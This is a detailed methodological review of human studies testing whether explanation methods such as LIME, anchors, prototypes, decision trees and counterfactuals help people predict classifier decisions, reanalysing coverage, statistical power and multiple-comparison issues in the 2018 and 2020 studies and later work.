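In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors, and 24 said they would be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but had been more precise with anchors. Many found a rule easier to apply than a combination of weights, especially when there was more than one explanation. They also said they felt more confident with anchors, although they had answered only about half as many items after one anchor as after one LIME explanation.

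### What happens if everyone has to answer

Human precision takes no account of declined items, so a method can score well by leading people to answer only the easiest cases. One way to include them is to suppose that participants had been forced to answer and had flipped a coin whenever they didn't know. If c is perceived coverage and p is human precision, the share of right answers would be

forced-answer accuracy = c · p + (1 − c) · 0.5

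For the Adult data after one anchor, this is 0.431 × 1.00 + 0.569 × 0.5, or about 72%. Ribeiro and colleagues did not publish such a score. The figures below are approximate arithmetic from their published averages, with the answers expressed per 100 items:

| Data and explanations seen | Right | Wrong | Declined | Forced-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 44 | 36 | 20 | 54% |
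| Adult, one LIME | 61 | 28 | 11 | 66% |
| Adult, one anchor | 43 | 0 | 57 | 72% |
| Adult, two LIME | 71 | 8 | 22 | 81% |
| Adult, two anchors | 54 | 8 | 38 | 73% |
| Re-arrest, none | 53 | 11 | 37 | 71% |
| Re-arrest, one LIME | 54 | 1 | 45 | 77% |
| Re-arrest, one anchor | 24 | 1 | 75 | 62% |
| Re-arrest, two LIME | 46 | 17 | 37 | 64% |
| Re-arrest, two anchors | 43 | 2 | 55 | 71% |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.)

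After one explanation, anchors still lead on the Adult data, by 72% to 66%, but on the re-arrest data they fall behind both LIME and no explanation. After two explanations, LIME leads on the Adult data and anchors lead on the re-arrest data. For the photographs, a random guess among five answers is right 20% of the time, so 0.2 replaces 0.5 in the formula. LIME leads by 47% to 43% on the first photograph and by 51% to 42% on the second, compared with 37% and 35% for no explanation. LIME is ahead in four of the six comparisons, although anchors had higher human precision in four of the six.

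On the Adult data, participants gave about as many right answers with one anchor as with no explanation, but wrong answers fell from 36 to zero. Participants had become much better at recognising which items they couldn't predict. On the re-arrest data, they gave 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 items but also 29 fewer right ones, which is a poor trade unless mistakes are very harmful.

Assuming a coin flip for declined items is pessimistic, because people often know something about them. The same problem arises in knowledge tests. In *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, McMahon, McClain and colleagues (2024) studied 396 school professionals who took two tests about autism. They warn that "don't know" hides partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two of four answers. They also found that a person's tendency to guess predicted the score better than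 any other factor they examined, including profession and experience with autistic students.

One of their corrections assigned random answers to the items that people had skipped or marked "don't know", which raised the average score on the multiple-choice test from 54% to 60%. The autism tests had counted these items as wrong, so cautious people lost points. The anchor study had the opposite bias because it left declined items out of the score, so caution could only help.

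If people guessed better than a coin flip on the items they declined, every score in the table would rise, but the order after one explanation would be unlikely to change. Assuming both groups guessed equally well, anchors would stay ahead on the Adult data as long as more than 39% of the guesses were right, and LIME would stay ahead on the re-arrest data unless more than 98% were right.

However, the anchor group might well have guessed better than the LIME group if both had been required to answer every item. After one anchor, participants declined 75% of the re-arrest items, although before seeing any explanation people had answered 63% of such items and got 83% of those right. They presumably still had that knowledge, and declined because the anchor didn't apply and they had been told to be very confident. If they had got 70% of the declined items right while the LIME group guessed at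 random, the two methods would have tied at 77%. The calculation shows how much the published ranking depends on the scoring, but it can't replace a test in which people had to answer every item.

### The value of declining and the advantage for narrow rules

There is a good argument for letting participants answer "I don't know". Someone who wrongly expects a model to approve a loan may act on it, while someone who knows they can't predict the decision can check first. Forcing an answer would hide this difference. It would also make anchors look worse for letting readers see when a rule doesn't apply, which Ribeiro and colleagues designed them to do.

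How much this matters depends on how serious a mistake is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a declined item earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses k points. With k = 1, this score ranks the methods in the same order as the coin-flip calculation. On the Adult data after one explanation, participants score 43 points per 100 items with anchors and 61 − 28k with LIME, so anchors are better whenever the penalty for a mistake is more than about 0.6 points. On the re-arrest data after one explanation, the penalty would have to be more than 50 points for anchors to be better, because participants made hardly any mistakes with either method.

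Research on language models that can refuse to answer has a stricter way of making such comparisons. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares systems at the same coverage, by adjusting the confidence threshold of one until it answers as many questions as the other. The paper gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has higher precision, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% about which it was most confident.

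Zhang and colleagues point out that, at a fixed coverage, a system can lower its error rate only by producing fewer wrong answers or by getting better at withholding the wrong ones instead of the right ones. The 2018 anchor study can't separate these two abilities in people, because participants gave either a prediction or "I don't know" and didn't rank their answers by confidence. On the Adult data, participants given one LIME explanation got 61 of every 100 items right, while the anchor group answered only 43. If the participants given LIME had known which answers to withhold, they could have matched the anchor group's perfect precision at the same coverage. The result is good evidence that anchors helped people decide when to answer, but not that people learned more about the model's decisions from anchors than from LIME.

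The scoring also favours narrow rules. An anchor with nine conditions may apply to none of the ten test records, and a careful participant who declines to make predictions for any of them makes no mistakes. Across many such participants, a few easy matches would bring human precision near 100%, even though the rules helped with almost no predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues published coverage next to precision, which lets readers notice this, but they based their conclusion that anchors lead to better predictions mainly on precision and time.

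Participants answered more items than a typical anchor covers. In the simulation, the average anchor covered at most 11% of Adult records and 7% of re-arrest records for any classifier, but after seeing one anchor, people answered 43% and 25%. The rules they saw may have been unusually broad, or they may have relied partly on the predictions they had browsed earlier and on common sense about income and crime. If they relied on this other information, the anchor was only partly responsible for their high precision. Hase and Bansal later required an answer to every item so that scores would not favour "overly niche explanations", and balanced the items so that guessing the true label would not help.

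## The 2020 comparison of five explanation methods

In July 2020, Hase and Bansal published a comparison of LIME, anchors, boundary paths, prototypes and the composite. They measured how accurately people predicted a model's decisions before and after seeing explanations, and judged each method by the change. Only two of their 20 estimates of this change were statistically significant, one for LIME and one for prototypes. Anchors, boundary paths and the composite did not clearly improve accuracy, but the study was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

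### The two tests, phase by phase

The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples from the validation data. Each came with its true label and the model's prediction, but no explanation.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. They could not look back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with an explanation of each prediction.
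4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again, still without looking back.

The counterfactual simulation test had only two:

1. Participants saw 32 inputs from the test data (or 16, if time was short), each with its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version. They predicted the model's output for the edited version.
2. They saw the same material again, together with an explanation of the model's prediction for the original input, and repeated their predictions.

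To make each edited version, Hase and Bansal drew 10,000 altered versions of the input. They chose at random whether the edit should keep or flip the original prediction, then picked any version that qualified. A typical test item was therefore not the smallest edit that flips the prediction, which is what a boundary path is meant to find.

In the forward test, the explanations described only the 16 examples, so participants had to draw general conclusions from them and remember those conclusions while predicting. In the counterfactual test, participants saw the explanation in the same spreadsheet row as the edited input.

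### The error that each control removes

Hase and Bansal built four controls into the design and argued that no earlier study had combined them.

They kept the explained examples separate from the test items in the forward test, because many explanations reveal the answer for the input they explain. They name three earlier studies that used the same inputs for explanation and testing. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem differently. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI had classified a curve, using a heatmap that marked the part that decided the class. The heatmap didn't show whether that part was a peak or a valley, so participants could see it during the test without being given the answer.

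The baseline round separates the effect of explanations from what people already know and what they learn by watching the model. Before seeing any explanations, participants already averaged 69.7% in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test. Without a baseline, a final score of 70% could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the explanations helped.

The baseline does not control for practice or fatigue, though. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the rounds to the explanations alone, but participants were also answering each item for the second time, and in the forward test they had studied the examples twice. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) recommend a control group that repeats the task without the intervention, because practice alone can change the results. The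 2020 study had no such group, so each change in accuracy may include some benefit from practice or some loss from fatigue.

Hase and Bansal did address another problem with before-and-after designs, regression to the mean. A group that does badly at first through bad luck will usually do better the second time, whatever happens in between. Hase and Bansal estimated each group's starting accuracy with a statistical model that pulls unusually low scores towards the overall average. They also checked that the largest improvements came from groups that had started above the average or within 1.15 points of it.

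Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of correct positive, wrong positive, correct negative and wrong negative predictions, so participants would score 50% if they guessed the true label or always answered "positive". On an ordinary sample of reviews, guessing the true label would have scored about 81%. They told participants about the balance and used a screening test to check that participants understood it. Because the model's mistakes made up half the items, compared with a fifth or less in ordinary use, the scores don't estimate how often people would predict these models correctly in practice.

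Finally, participants had to answer every item, which removes the advantage that narrow rules had in the 2018 study. In their talk, Hase and Bansal mention the alternative of penalizing participants who decline to answer. Forcing answers also makes the averages noisier, because a lucky guess counts as much as a prediction based on understanding.

All participants working on the same dataset also saw the same inputs, so no method was tested on easier items than another. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this made their estimates less precise, because precision depends on the number of items as well as the number of participants, and adding participants added no new items.

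### Small models and few participants

Both models were small. The model for the Adult data had two hidden layers of 50 units each. The text model was a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, and followed a design from 2016. It was already dated when the study came out. It reached 81% accuracy on the study's film reviews. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reports a best accuracy of 97.2% as of May 2020 on SST-2, another collection of film-review sentences. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well people could predict a large language model with the same explanations.

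The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal required this background because the explanations involve quantities such as conditional probabilities. Participants came in person, earned $15 an hour, and took a quiz after short lessons on the task and their explanation method. Two did too poorly on the quiz to continue, and Hase and Bansal excluded a third who had finished implausibly fast. Ten of the remaining 29 returned for a second test with a new dataset and method, for a total of 39 tests.

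Five methods and two datasets make ten conditions, so there were about four tests per condition. The tests produced 2,166 responses, or about 56 per test, counting only items that a participant answered both before and after the explanations. Some participants had to leave before finishing.

Hase and Bansal assigned participants to conditions at random until each condition had at least three full tests, then assigned everyone else to the composite. The composite received 574 responses, while the other methods received between 369 and 415. This gave more data on the newest method but slightly weakened the comparison, because the later participants may have differed from the earlier ones. Makin and Orban de Xivry advise testing groups at the same time with random assignment.

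### Changes in accuracy after explanations

The tables below give the change in accuracy in percentage points. The number after ± is half the width of the 95% confidence interval. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large in either direction if explanations had no effect. By convention, a result with p below .05 is statistically significant.

Grouped by dataset, with both tests combined:

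| Method | Reviews | p | Adult records | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | .834 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | .014 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | .704 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | .234 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | .421 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | .711 |
| Boundary path | −1.93 ± 13.25 | .756 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | .271 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | .486 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | .952 |

Grouped by test, with both datasets combined:

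| Method | Forward | p | Counterfactual | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | .197 | +5.25 ± 10.59 | .309 |
| Anchor | +0.86 ± 10.48 | .869 | +5.66 ± 7.91 | .140 |
| Prototype | −2.64 ± 9.59 | .566 | +9.53 ± 8.55 | .032 |
| Boundary path | −0.92 ± 11.87 | .876 | +2.48 ± 11.62 | .667 |
| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | .618 | +7.36 ± 9.38 | .122 |

The largest improvement came from LIME on the Adult data, where accuracy rose from 70.7% to 82.0%. LIME made almost no difference on the reviews, perhaps because two reviews may have no important words in common, whereas every Adult record has the same columns, so a weight for marital status in one explanation is useful for the next record. The best final accuracy on the reviews was only 66.5%, with the composite, compared with 50% for guessing.

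Anchors had a positive estimate in all four groupings, but none was significant. Averaged over all responses, the published figures work out to a change of between 5 and 6 points for LIME, about 3 for anchors and for prototypes, between 2 and 3 for the composite, and about 1 for boundary paths. Boundary paths had their highest estimate on the Adult data and a slightly negative one on the reviews, perhaps because the edited sentences were harder to understand.

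The composite included a LIME explanation, yet on the Adult data people improved by 11 points with LIME alone and by 0.3 with the composite. The difference between the two changes could be chance, because it is 10.9 points with a margin of about ±13.6, treating the groups as independent. If the difference is real, the other three explanations must have distracted people from the LIME explanation or misled them. The results neither support nor refute the hypothesis that combined explanations help people predict better than single ones.

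### Why the forward test was harder for some methods

Anchors, prototypes, boundary paths and the composite all had higher estimates in the counterfactual test than in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them alongside the input. Some participants also said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples by the time they had to predict.

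Anchors are also at a disadvantage in the forward test, because 16 rules as narrow as "bittersweet" will leave most reviews uncovered. Hase and Bansal could have used submodular pick to choose examples whose explanations cover more inputs. They didn't, because boundary paths and prototypes have no comparable notion of coverage and because they doubted it would help with text. They concede that LIME and anchors might have done better in the forward test with it. Someone using anchors in practice could choose them this way, so the forward result probably understates what a good set of anchors can do, at least for tabular data.

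In the counterfactual test, people can benefit from an anchor even when they misread it, as with the "bittersweet" review. Suppose, using invented figures, that the anchor still applies to 60% of the edited versions that keep the prediction and 5% of those that flip it. A participant who answers "same" when the rule applies and "flipped" when it doesn't will be right about 78% of the time. This works because half the test items flip. If only one edit in ten flipped the prediction, "same" would still be right about four times in five when the rule no longer applied. An improvement in this test is therefore weaker evidence that people understood the rule than it first appears.

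Another limitation is that many of the edited reviews were worded unnaturally, so people's accuracy on them may not carry over to realistic edits. Hase and Bansal also gave every group the same number of explained examples and let people read at their own pace. They point out that a study could instead hold reading time or each method's computation time constant. Equal reading time would probably have worsened the composite's results, since it has the most to read.

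### What the intervals leave open

Hase and Bansal calculated the intervals with a block bootstrap. They repeatedly sampled participants and items from each condition, with replacement, and computed the change in accuracy for each sample. The spread of these changes gives the interval.

They resampled whole participants because one person's answers are related. Someone who understands LIME well tends to do better on many items, so 50 answers from that person carry less information than 50 answers from different people. Treating related answers as independent makes an estimate look more precise than it is, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also resamples whole groups of related answers. But most conditions in the 2020 comparison had only three or four participants, so its intervals are rough.

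The confidence intervals have half-widths of 8 to 13 points, so they don't rule out effects that would matter. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a high p-value can't show that an effect is absent, because the calculation assumes there is none. Halsey recommends deciding on the smallest effect that would matter and checking whether the confidence interval excludes it.

If that smallest effect is a gain of 5 points, the 2020 study does not rule it out for any method, because 5 points lies inside all 20 intervals. The interval for anchors on the Adult data, for example, runs from −3.6 to +13.6, so anchors may have made people slightly worse at predicting the model's decisions, or may have helped them more than LIME appeared to.

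The study is somewhat more informative about large gains. Baer and colleagues used 10 points, or two answers in 20, as their threshold for a meaningful difference. Of the 20 intervals, 18 include a gain of that size; the exceptions are prototypes and the composite in forward simulation. Halsey notes that 90% intervals suit this kind of check. Narrowing the published intervals to 90% would exclude a 10-point gain in eight cases, including anchors and boundary paths on the reviews and in forward simulation, and the composite on the Adult data. So there is some evidence that these methods bring no large benefit in those settings, but no evidence that they bring no benefit at all.

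Hase and Bansal urge caution because the intervals are wide, and write that other methods may improve simulatability but that the study did not estimate this precisely. In the abstract, they are bolder and call the results the first "reliable and comprehensive" estimates. The study's design makes the estimates less biased than earlier ones, but they are imprecise because there were so few participants.

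Statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real effect of a given size, gives another view of the problem. A typical half-width in the tables is 9.6 points, so an observed change has to be about that large to count as significant. By a rough calculation from this figure, the study had a 17% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points and a 53% chance of detecting one of 10. To have the usual 80% chance, the true gain would have had to be about 14 points. (The calculation uses assumed gains because Card and colleagues warn against computing power from the effect a study happened to observe.)

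Card and colleagues found the same weakness in much of the research on language processing at the time. They examined studies in which people rated the output of language systems, and concluded that the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only large differences. Baer and colleagues ran a far larger study, with about 50 people per group, and planned for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. Even so, one of their five comparisons, a drop of 6.6 points, was inconclusive.

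Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy, because in a small study only an unusually large observed effect reaches significance. If the true gain were 5 points, an estimate in the 2020 study would typically have to be almost twice that to be significant. LIME's gain of 11 points on the Adult data and the prototype's gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation may both be real but overestimated.

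### Two significant results among 20 tests

If no explanation had any effect, 20 tests with a threshold of .05 would still produce one significant result on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of two or more would be about 26%. These tests are not independent, because Hase and Bansal analysed the same responses twice, grouped once by dataset and once by test. The 26% is only a rough guide, but two significant results would not be surprising.

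A Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold falls from .05 to .0025, below the p-values of .014 for LIME and .032 for prototypes. Neither result would be significant even at the threshold of .01, which corrects for only the five tests in its own column. Hase and Bansal mention no such correction in their paper.

Bonferroni is too strict for overlapping tests. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), an experiment with many related comparisons, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead because a Bonferroni-type correction would miss more real effects. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false findings among the results a study reports as significant. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with .05/m, the second with 2 × .05/m and so on, and accepts every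 result up to the last one that passes. Like Bonferroni, it rejects both results in the 2020 study, whether m is 20 or 5.

Some researchers would object to correcting for multiple comparisons here. Baer and colleagues made no correction for their five comparisons, arguing that each answered a separate question, and one could argue the same for five explanation methods. But Baer's team had registered its comparisons before collecting data, which leaves less room for highlighting a lucky result. The improvement with LIME on the Adult data is the best-supported finding in the 2020 study, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

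A significant result for LIME and a non-significant one for anchors also don't show that LIME is better. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this inference a very common mistake and recommend testing the difference between the two effects directly. Hase and Bansal report no such tests between methods. On the Adult data, LIME's estimate is 6.2 points above that of anchors, with a margin of roughly ±12.3 points, assuming the two groups are independent. The difference between prototypes and boundary paths in counterfactual simulation is 7.1 points, with a margin of about ±14.4. The study therefore doesn't establish a ranking of the five methods.

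### Averages that could hide different patterns

Each figure in the two tables is an average over either both tests or both datasets. Hase and Bansal don't report separate results for each test on each dataset, such as the result for anchors on reviews in the counterfactual test. They presumably pooled the data because each test had only about 100 responses per method on each dataset, from a handful of people.

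As a result, very different patterns could lie behind the same averages. Here are two invented ones for anchors, assuming equal numbers of responses in all four combinations:

| Combination | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, forward | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| Reviews, counterfactual | +3.4 | +8.4 |
| Adult, forward | +1.7 | +6.7 |
| Adult, counterfactual | +8.3 | +3.3 |

Both patterns reproduce the four published averages for anchors to within 0.2 points. In pattern A, anchors are most useful for judging edits to a table. In pattern B, they are most useful for judging edits to a review and harmful for predicting new reviews. Someone deciding where to use anchors would want to know which pattern is closer to the truth.

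The same applies to the two significant results. LIME's improvement on the Adult data could come mostly from forward simulation, mostly from counterfactual simulation, or about equally from both. Hase and Bansal describe LIME as improving both kinds of simulatability for tables, but an average over both tests can't show that it improved each one.

### How people rated the explanations

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 in answer to the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Hase and Bansal told them to judge how well it showed the reasons for the prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. The average ratings, with 95% intervals, were:

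| Method | Reviews | Adult records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 ± 1.47 | 5.36 ± 0.63 |
| Composite | 4.47 ± 0.58 | 5.10 ± 1.04 |
| Prototype | 4.45 ± 1.02 | 4.20 ± 0.82 |
| Anchor | 3.86 ± 0.59 | 4.99 ± 0.71 |
| Boundary path | 3.85 ± 0.60 | 4.61 ± 1.14 |

The composite came second on both datasets. Boundary paths and anchors received almost identical low ratings on the reviews, and prototypes came last on the Adult data. Every method except prototypes received higher ratings on the Adult data than on the reviews. Most of the intervals overlap, and individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations between 1.4 and 2.1 points.

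A developer choosing by ratings would have preferred the composite to anchors on the Adult data, but anchors had the larger estimated gain in accuracy, at 5 points compared with 0.3. Neither difference is statistically clear. A better check on the ratings is whether a person who rates an explanation highly is also more likely to predict correctly with it.

Hase and Bansal tested this with the second round of the counterfactual test, in which participants rated the explanation of the original prediction and then predicted the output for the edited version. For the reviews, with 640 pairs of a rating and a prediction, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in expected accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For the Adult data, with 515 pairs, the range was −2.6 to +5.3.

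People use rating scales differently, so the researchers repeated the analysis for the reviews, measuring each rating against that person's own average. A rating one standard deviation above the average was associated with a change of between −3.9 and +12.2 points. They found no reliable link but state explicitly that they had not ruled one out, and a link at the upper limit, about 12 points, would be strong.

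Hase and Bansal also checked whether people gave explanations higher ratings when the model was right. Explanations of correct predictions averaged 4.44 on the reviews and 5.09 on the Adult data, compared with 4.12 and 4.64 for incorrect ones. They report that the differences were not significant, but both were in the same direction, so people may have slightly preferred explanations of correct predictions.

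Baer and colleagues later found a similarly weak link between ratings and accuracy in their larger study of heatmaps. Each of four groups saw heatmaps that overlapped the decisive part of the curve by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Averaged across the groups, the correlation between forward simulation accuracy and each of five ratings was at most 0.24. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 with fully correct heatmaps, but mostly fell to near zero with less accurate ones. In the group with 55% overlap, participants predicted the AI's decisions correctly 52.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood how it worked.

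## Later human studies of rules, weights and counterfactuals

Most conditions in Hase and Bansal's 2020 comparison had only three or four participants. Later experiments recruited hundreds of people, but they also changed the explanations and usually the task, so their results cannot simply be pooled with the earlier ones.

### Predicting a network from a tree or from weights

The closest successor is *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), which measured forward and counterfactual simulation with 340 online participants. A small neural network sorted wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes for each. It was right on 85% of held-out wines and 78% of held-out mushrooms.

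The explanations were global, meaning that participants saw the same one for every input. Rawshan and colleagues made them by fitting two simpler models that imitated the network. The "weights" explanation was a linear model, in which the reader multiplies each attribute's value by a factor, adds the results and checks whether the total is above or below zero. The "rules" explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart that compares one attribute at a time with a threshold until it reaches a class.

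A path through such a tree is an if-then rule, much like an anchor. One pilot participant read from a tree that a wine with alcohol above 11, vinegar taint below 0.56 and sulphates above 0.5 belonged to "Type 2". But a tree gives an answer for every input, so its readers never have to decide whether a rule applies, the question that led people to decline so many items in the 2018 study. A tree also describes the simpler model, whereas the anchor search tests each rule on the model being explained.

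Participants saw the classes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so they couldn't use what they knew about wine or poisonous mushrooms. The network assigned half the test items to each class, and the simpler model agreed with it on 90% of the items. Someone who guessed would therefore score about 50% in forward simulation, and someone who applied the explanation perfectly would score 90%.

The study ran as follows:

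1. Participants took a tutorial and answered screening questions. Another 300 people failed the screening, and the researchers excluded them.
2. In 40 forward trials, participants predicted the network's class, sometimes with the explanation visible and sometimes without it. After each trial they saw the network's answer.
3. In 40 counterfactual trials, they changed one attribute of an input to make the network switch class. The explanation was visible in half of these trials, and they got no feedback.

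Participants predicted the network's decision correctly in 78.7% of mushroom trials and 74.8% of wine trials when the tree was on the screen, but in only 63.9% of trials on both datasets when they had to remember it. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference for participants who saw weights. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that a tree is harder to recall than to read, while people absorb weights more easily.

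Which explanation worked better depended on the data. When participants could see the explanations, they did better with rules than with weights on the mushroom data (78.7% to 65.6%). When they worked from memory, they did better with weights than with rules on the wine data (72.3% to 63.9%). Rawshan and colleagues point out that the relationships in the mushroom data are less linear, which suits a tree, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

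The trials without a visible explanation are not a true baseline, because participants had studied the explanation in the tutorial and kept seeing it in other trials. Feedback from the network also gave them examples to learn from. No group went without explanations. The gain of 11 to 15 points for rules therefore measures the benefit of having the tree in view. It can't be compared directly with the changes measured in 2020, when participants made their first predictions before seeing any explanation.

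The finding about memory is relevant to the 2020 forward test, though, because participants there also had to answer from memory. If rules are particularly hard to recall, this would have lowered scores more with anchors than with LIME. Sixteen separate anchors are probably harder to remember than one tree with two or three levels.

In the counterfactual task, people who saw weights succeeded in 43.6% of wine trials, compared with 26.8% for those who saw rules. The explanations did not differ significantly on the mushroom trials. Rawshan and colleagues describe counterfactual tasks as inherently harder than forward ones, but the scores partly reflect the task format. Guessing between two classes in a forward task is right half the time, but changing one of six attributes at random won't necessarily succeed that often. Participants also had to come up with the change themselves, while those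 in the 2020 study only judged one they were given, so 43.6% here may reflect more understanding than 50% there.

Earlier comparisons of rules and weights also had mixed results. According to Rawshan and colleagues, Slack and colleagues found in 2019 that people could follow decision trees more easily than logistic regression, while Arora and colleagues found in 2022 that information from a linear model helped people in a text-editing task. Rawshan and colleagues also interpret the 2020 comparison as favoring LIME over rules, although the difference between LIME and anchors in that study was well within the margin of error. Their own data support their view that neither rules nor weights are better in general.

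### How people worked out their answers

Before the main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while doing the same tasks. They identified seven strategies:

| Task | Explanation | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Multiplies the largest factors by their values and adds them up roughly |
| Forward | Weights | Skips the arithmetic and judges from each factor's sign and how high the value looks |
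| Forward | Rules | Follows the tree from the top, one threshold at a time |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Calculates how far one attribute must move to bring the total past zero |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Moves an influential attribute until the prediction feels likely to flip |
| Counterfactual | Rules | Moves an attribute past a threshold, usually at the top or bottom of the path |
| Counterfactual | Either | Repeats a change from an earlier trial |

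One student, for example, wanted to bring a total of 290 below zero by changing a mushroom's height, which had a weight of 90. He divided 290 by 90, got a little over 3, and considered reducing the height by 4. When students could not see the weights, they did not attempt this calculation and relied on a rough sense of which attributes mattered.

To estimate which strategies the 340 participants used, Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of a reader, called CoXAM. It includes a memory from which facts can fade, and it treats each answer as a noisy judgement. When it imitates someone adding up weights, the strength of the evidence is

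e = |Σ wᵣxᵣ| / Σ |wᵣxᵣ|

where xᵣ is the value of attribute r and wᵣ is its factor. If three attributes contribute +6, +4 and +1, they all point the same way and e is 1. If they contribute +6, −4 and +1, the total is 3, the sizes add up to 11 and e is only 0.27. The simulated reader is then slower and more likely to give the wrong answer.

CoXAM chooses among strategies by weighing accuracy against time:

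V = U − γT

Here U is the probability that the strategy gives the right answer, T is the expected time in seconds, and γ is how much accuracy the reader would give up to save a second. With γ at 0.02, a strategy that saves two seconds is worth choosing even if it lowers accuracy by up to four percentage points. Reinforcement learning trains the part of CoXAM that chooses the strategy.

For the wine data, CoXAM estimated that people shown weights were right 73.3% of the time when they judged by sign and size, but only 48.1% when they did the sums, no better than guessing. For the mushroom data, doing the sums was more accurate (62.7% versus 52.8%). The researchers attribute the difference to the harder mental arithmetic that the wine data required. Giving people exact numbers can therefore make them less accurate if they try to calculate with them.

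In the counterfactual task, the least successful strategy was to repeat an earlier change. CoXAM estimates that people who saw rules used this strategy in about 43% of trials. Because people using it ignore the explanation, some of their poor performance on the wines may not be due to the rules.

These estimates are less certain than the accuracy figures, because the researchers inferred the strategies from the 340 participants' answers and didn't ask about them directly. CoXAM's simulated groups matched the human groups closely in the forward task, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, but the researchers had tuned the model to each participant's answers in that task. In the counterfactual task the typical error was 5.5 points. Even where the model fits well, people may have reached the same answers in some other way.

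### Crossing the wrong boundary

CoXAM's results also suggest that rules did so badly in the counterfactual task on the wines because many edits changed the visible tree's prediction without changing the network's. When simulated readers pushed an attribute past a threshold in the tree, they flipped the tree's prediction 61.3% of the time but the network's only 33.2% of the time. On the mushrooms, the figures were 69.4% and 49.0%.

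This can happen even though the tree and the network agreed on 90% of the original inputs, because a small edit tends to land in the region where the two models disagree. Suppose the tree switches class at an alcohol level of 11 and the network switches at 11.6 for a particular wine. They agree on wines with levels of 9 or 13. But someone who reads the tree and raises the alcohol from 10.8 to 11.1 will wrongly expect the network's prediction to change.

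Rawshan and colleagues found that simulated readers succeeded more often when they moved the attribute well past the threshold. But real participants who saw rules made relatively cautious changes, probably because they had a specific threshold in mind.

A boundary path from the 2020 study always ends past the classifier's own boundary, so it avoids this fault. But it shows only that one crossing, whereas people can use a tree to guess the model's decision on any input, even if some of those guesses are wrong near the boundary.

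### The hybrid condition was not a composite

One group in the study, which Rawshan and colleagues call the hybrid condition, saw both rules and weights, but never together. The software chose one of the two at random each time it showed an explanation. The condition therefore tested whether people could switch between formats, and it provides no direct evidence about displays that combine explanations.

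Hiding the explanation made no significant difference to the hybrid group's forward predictions. CoXAM estimated that these participants preferred to use the tree, even on the wine data, where using the weights was slightly more accurate. Following the tree took 9.1 seconds on average, compared with 11.1 for the weights. The 2018 study also found that people answered faster with rules. If readers of a composite behave the same way, they may use whichever part is quickest and ignore more accurate information next to it.

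### Deciding about a loan with anchors or counterfactuals

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested actual anchors in a different task. Their 288 online participants decided whether to accept or reject loan applications with the help of a model made of 100 decision trees. Each participant belonged to one of six groups:

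- no AI;
- the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy;
- the same information with three similar applications from the training data;
- the same information with SHAP weights;
- the same information with an anchor;
- the same information with three counterfactual records from DiCE, the method that returns several varied records with the desired prediction.

The anchors had a precision threshold of 95%. Participants saw one row per condition, along with the rule's precision and coverage, so they had more information about its reliability than the rule alone provides.

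After eight practice loans with feedback, participants decided eight more without it. A decision was correct if it matched the true outcome in the data, whatever the AI had predicted. Cau and Spano deliberately chose loans on which the AI did worse than usual, so it was right on only five of the eight. A participant who could predict the AI perfectly and always followed it would have scored 62.5%. Accuracy in this study therefore does not measure simulatability. Participants also had no need to predict the AI, because its prediction was on the screen.

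Anchors had no clear effect on accuracy. Cau and Spano had expected SHAP weights to do best, but the improvement (p = .035) was not significant at their threshold of .01, which accounted for testing several hypotheses. The improvement with counterfactuals was closer to the threshold but also missed it (p = .015). Counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by an estimated factor of about 1.5, which would raise accuracy from 50% to about 60%. Cau and Spano write in the abstract that counterfactuals enhanced accuracy, but their main test doesn't establish this.

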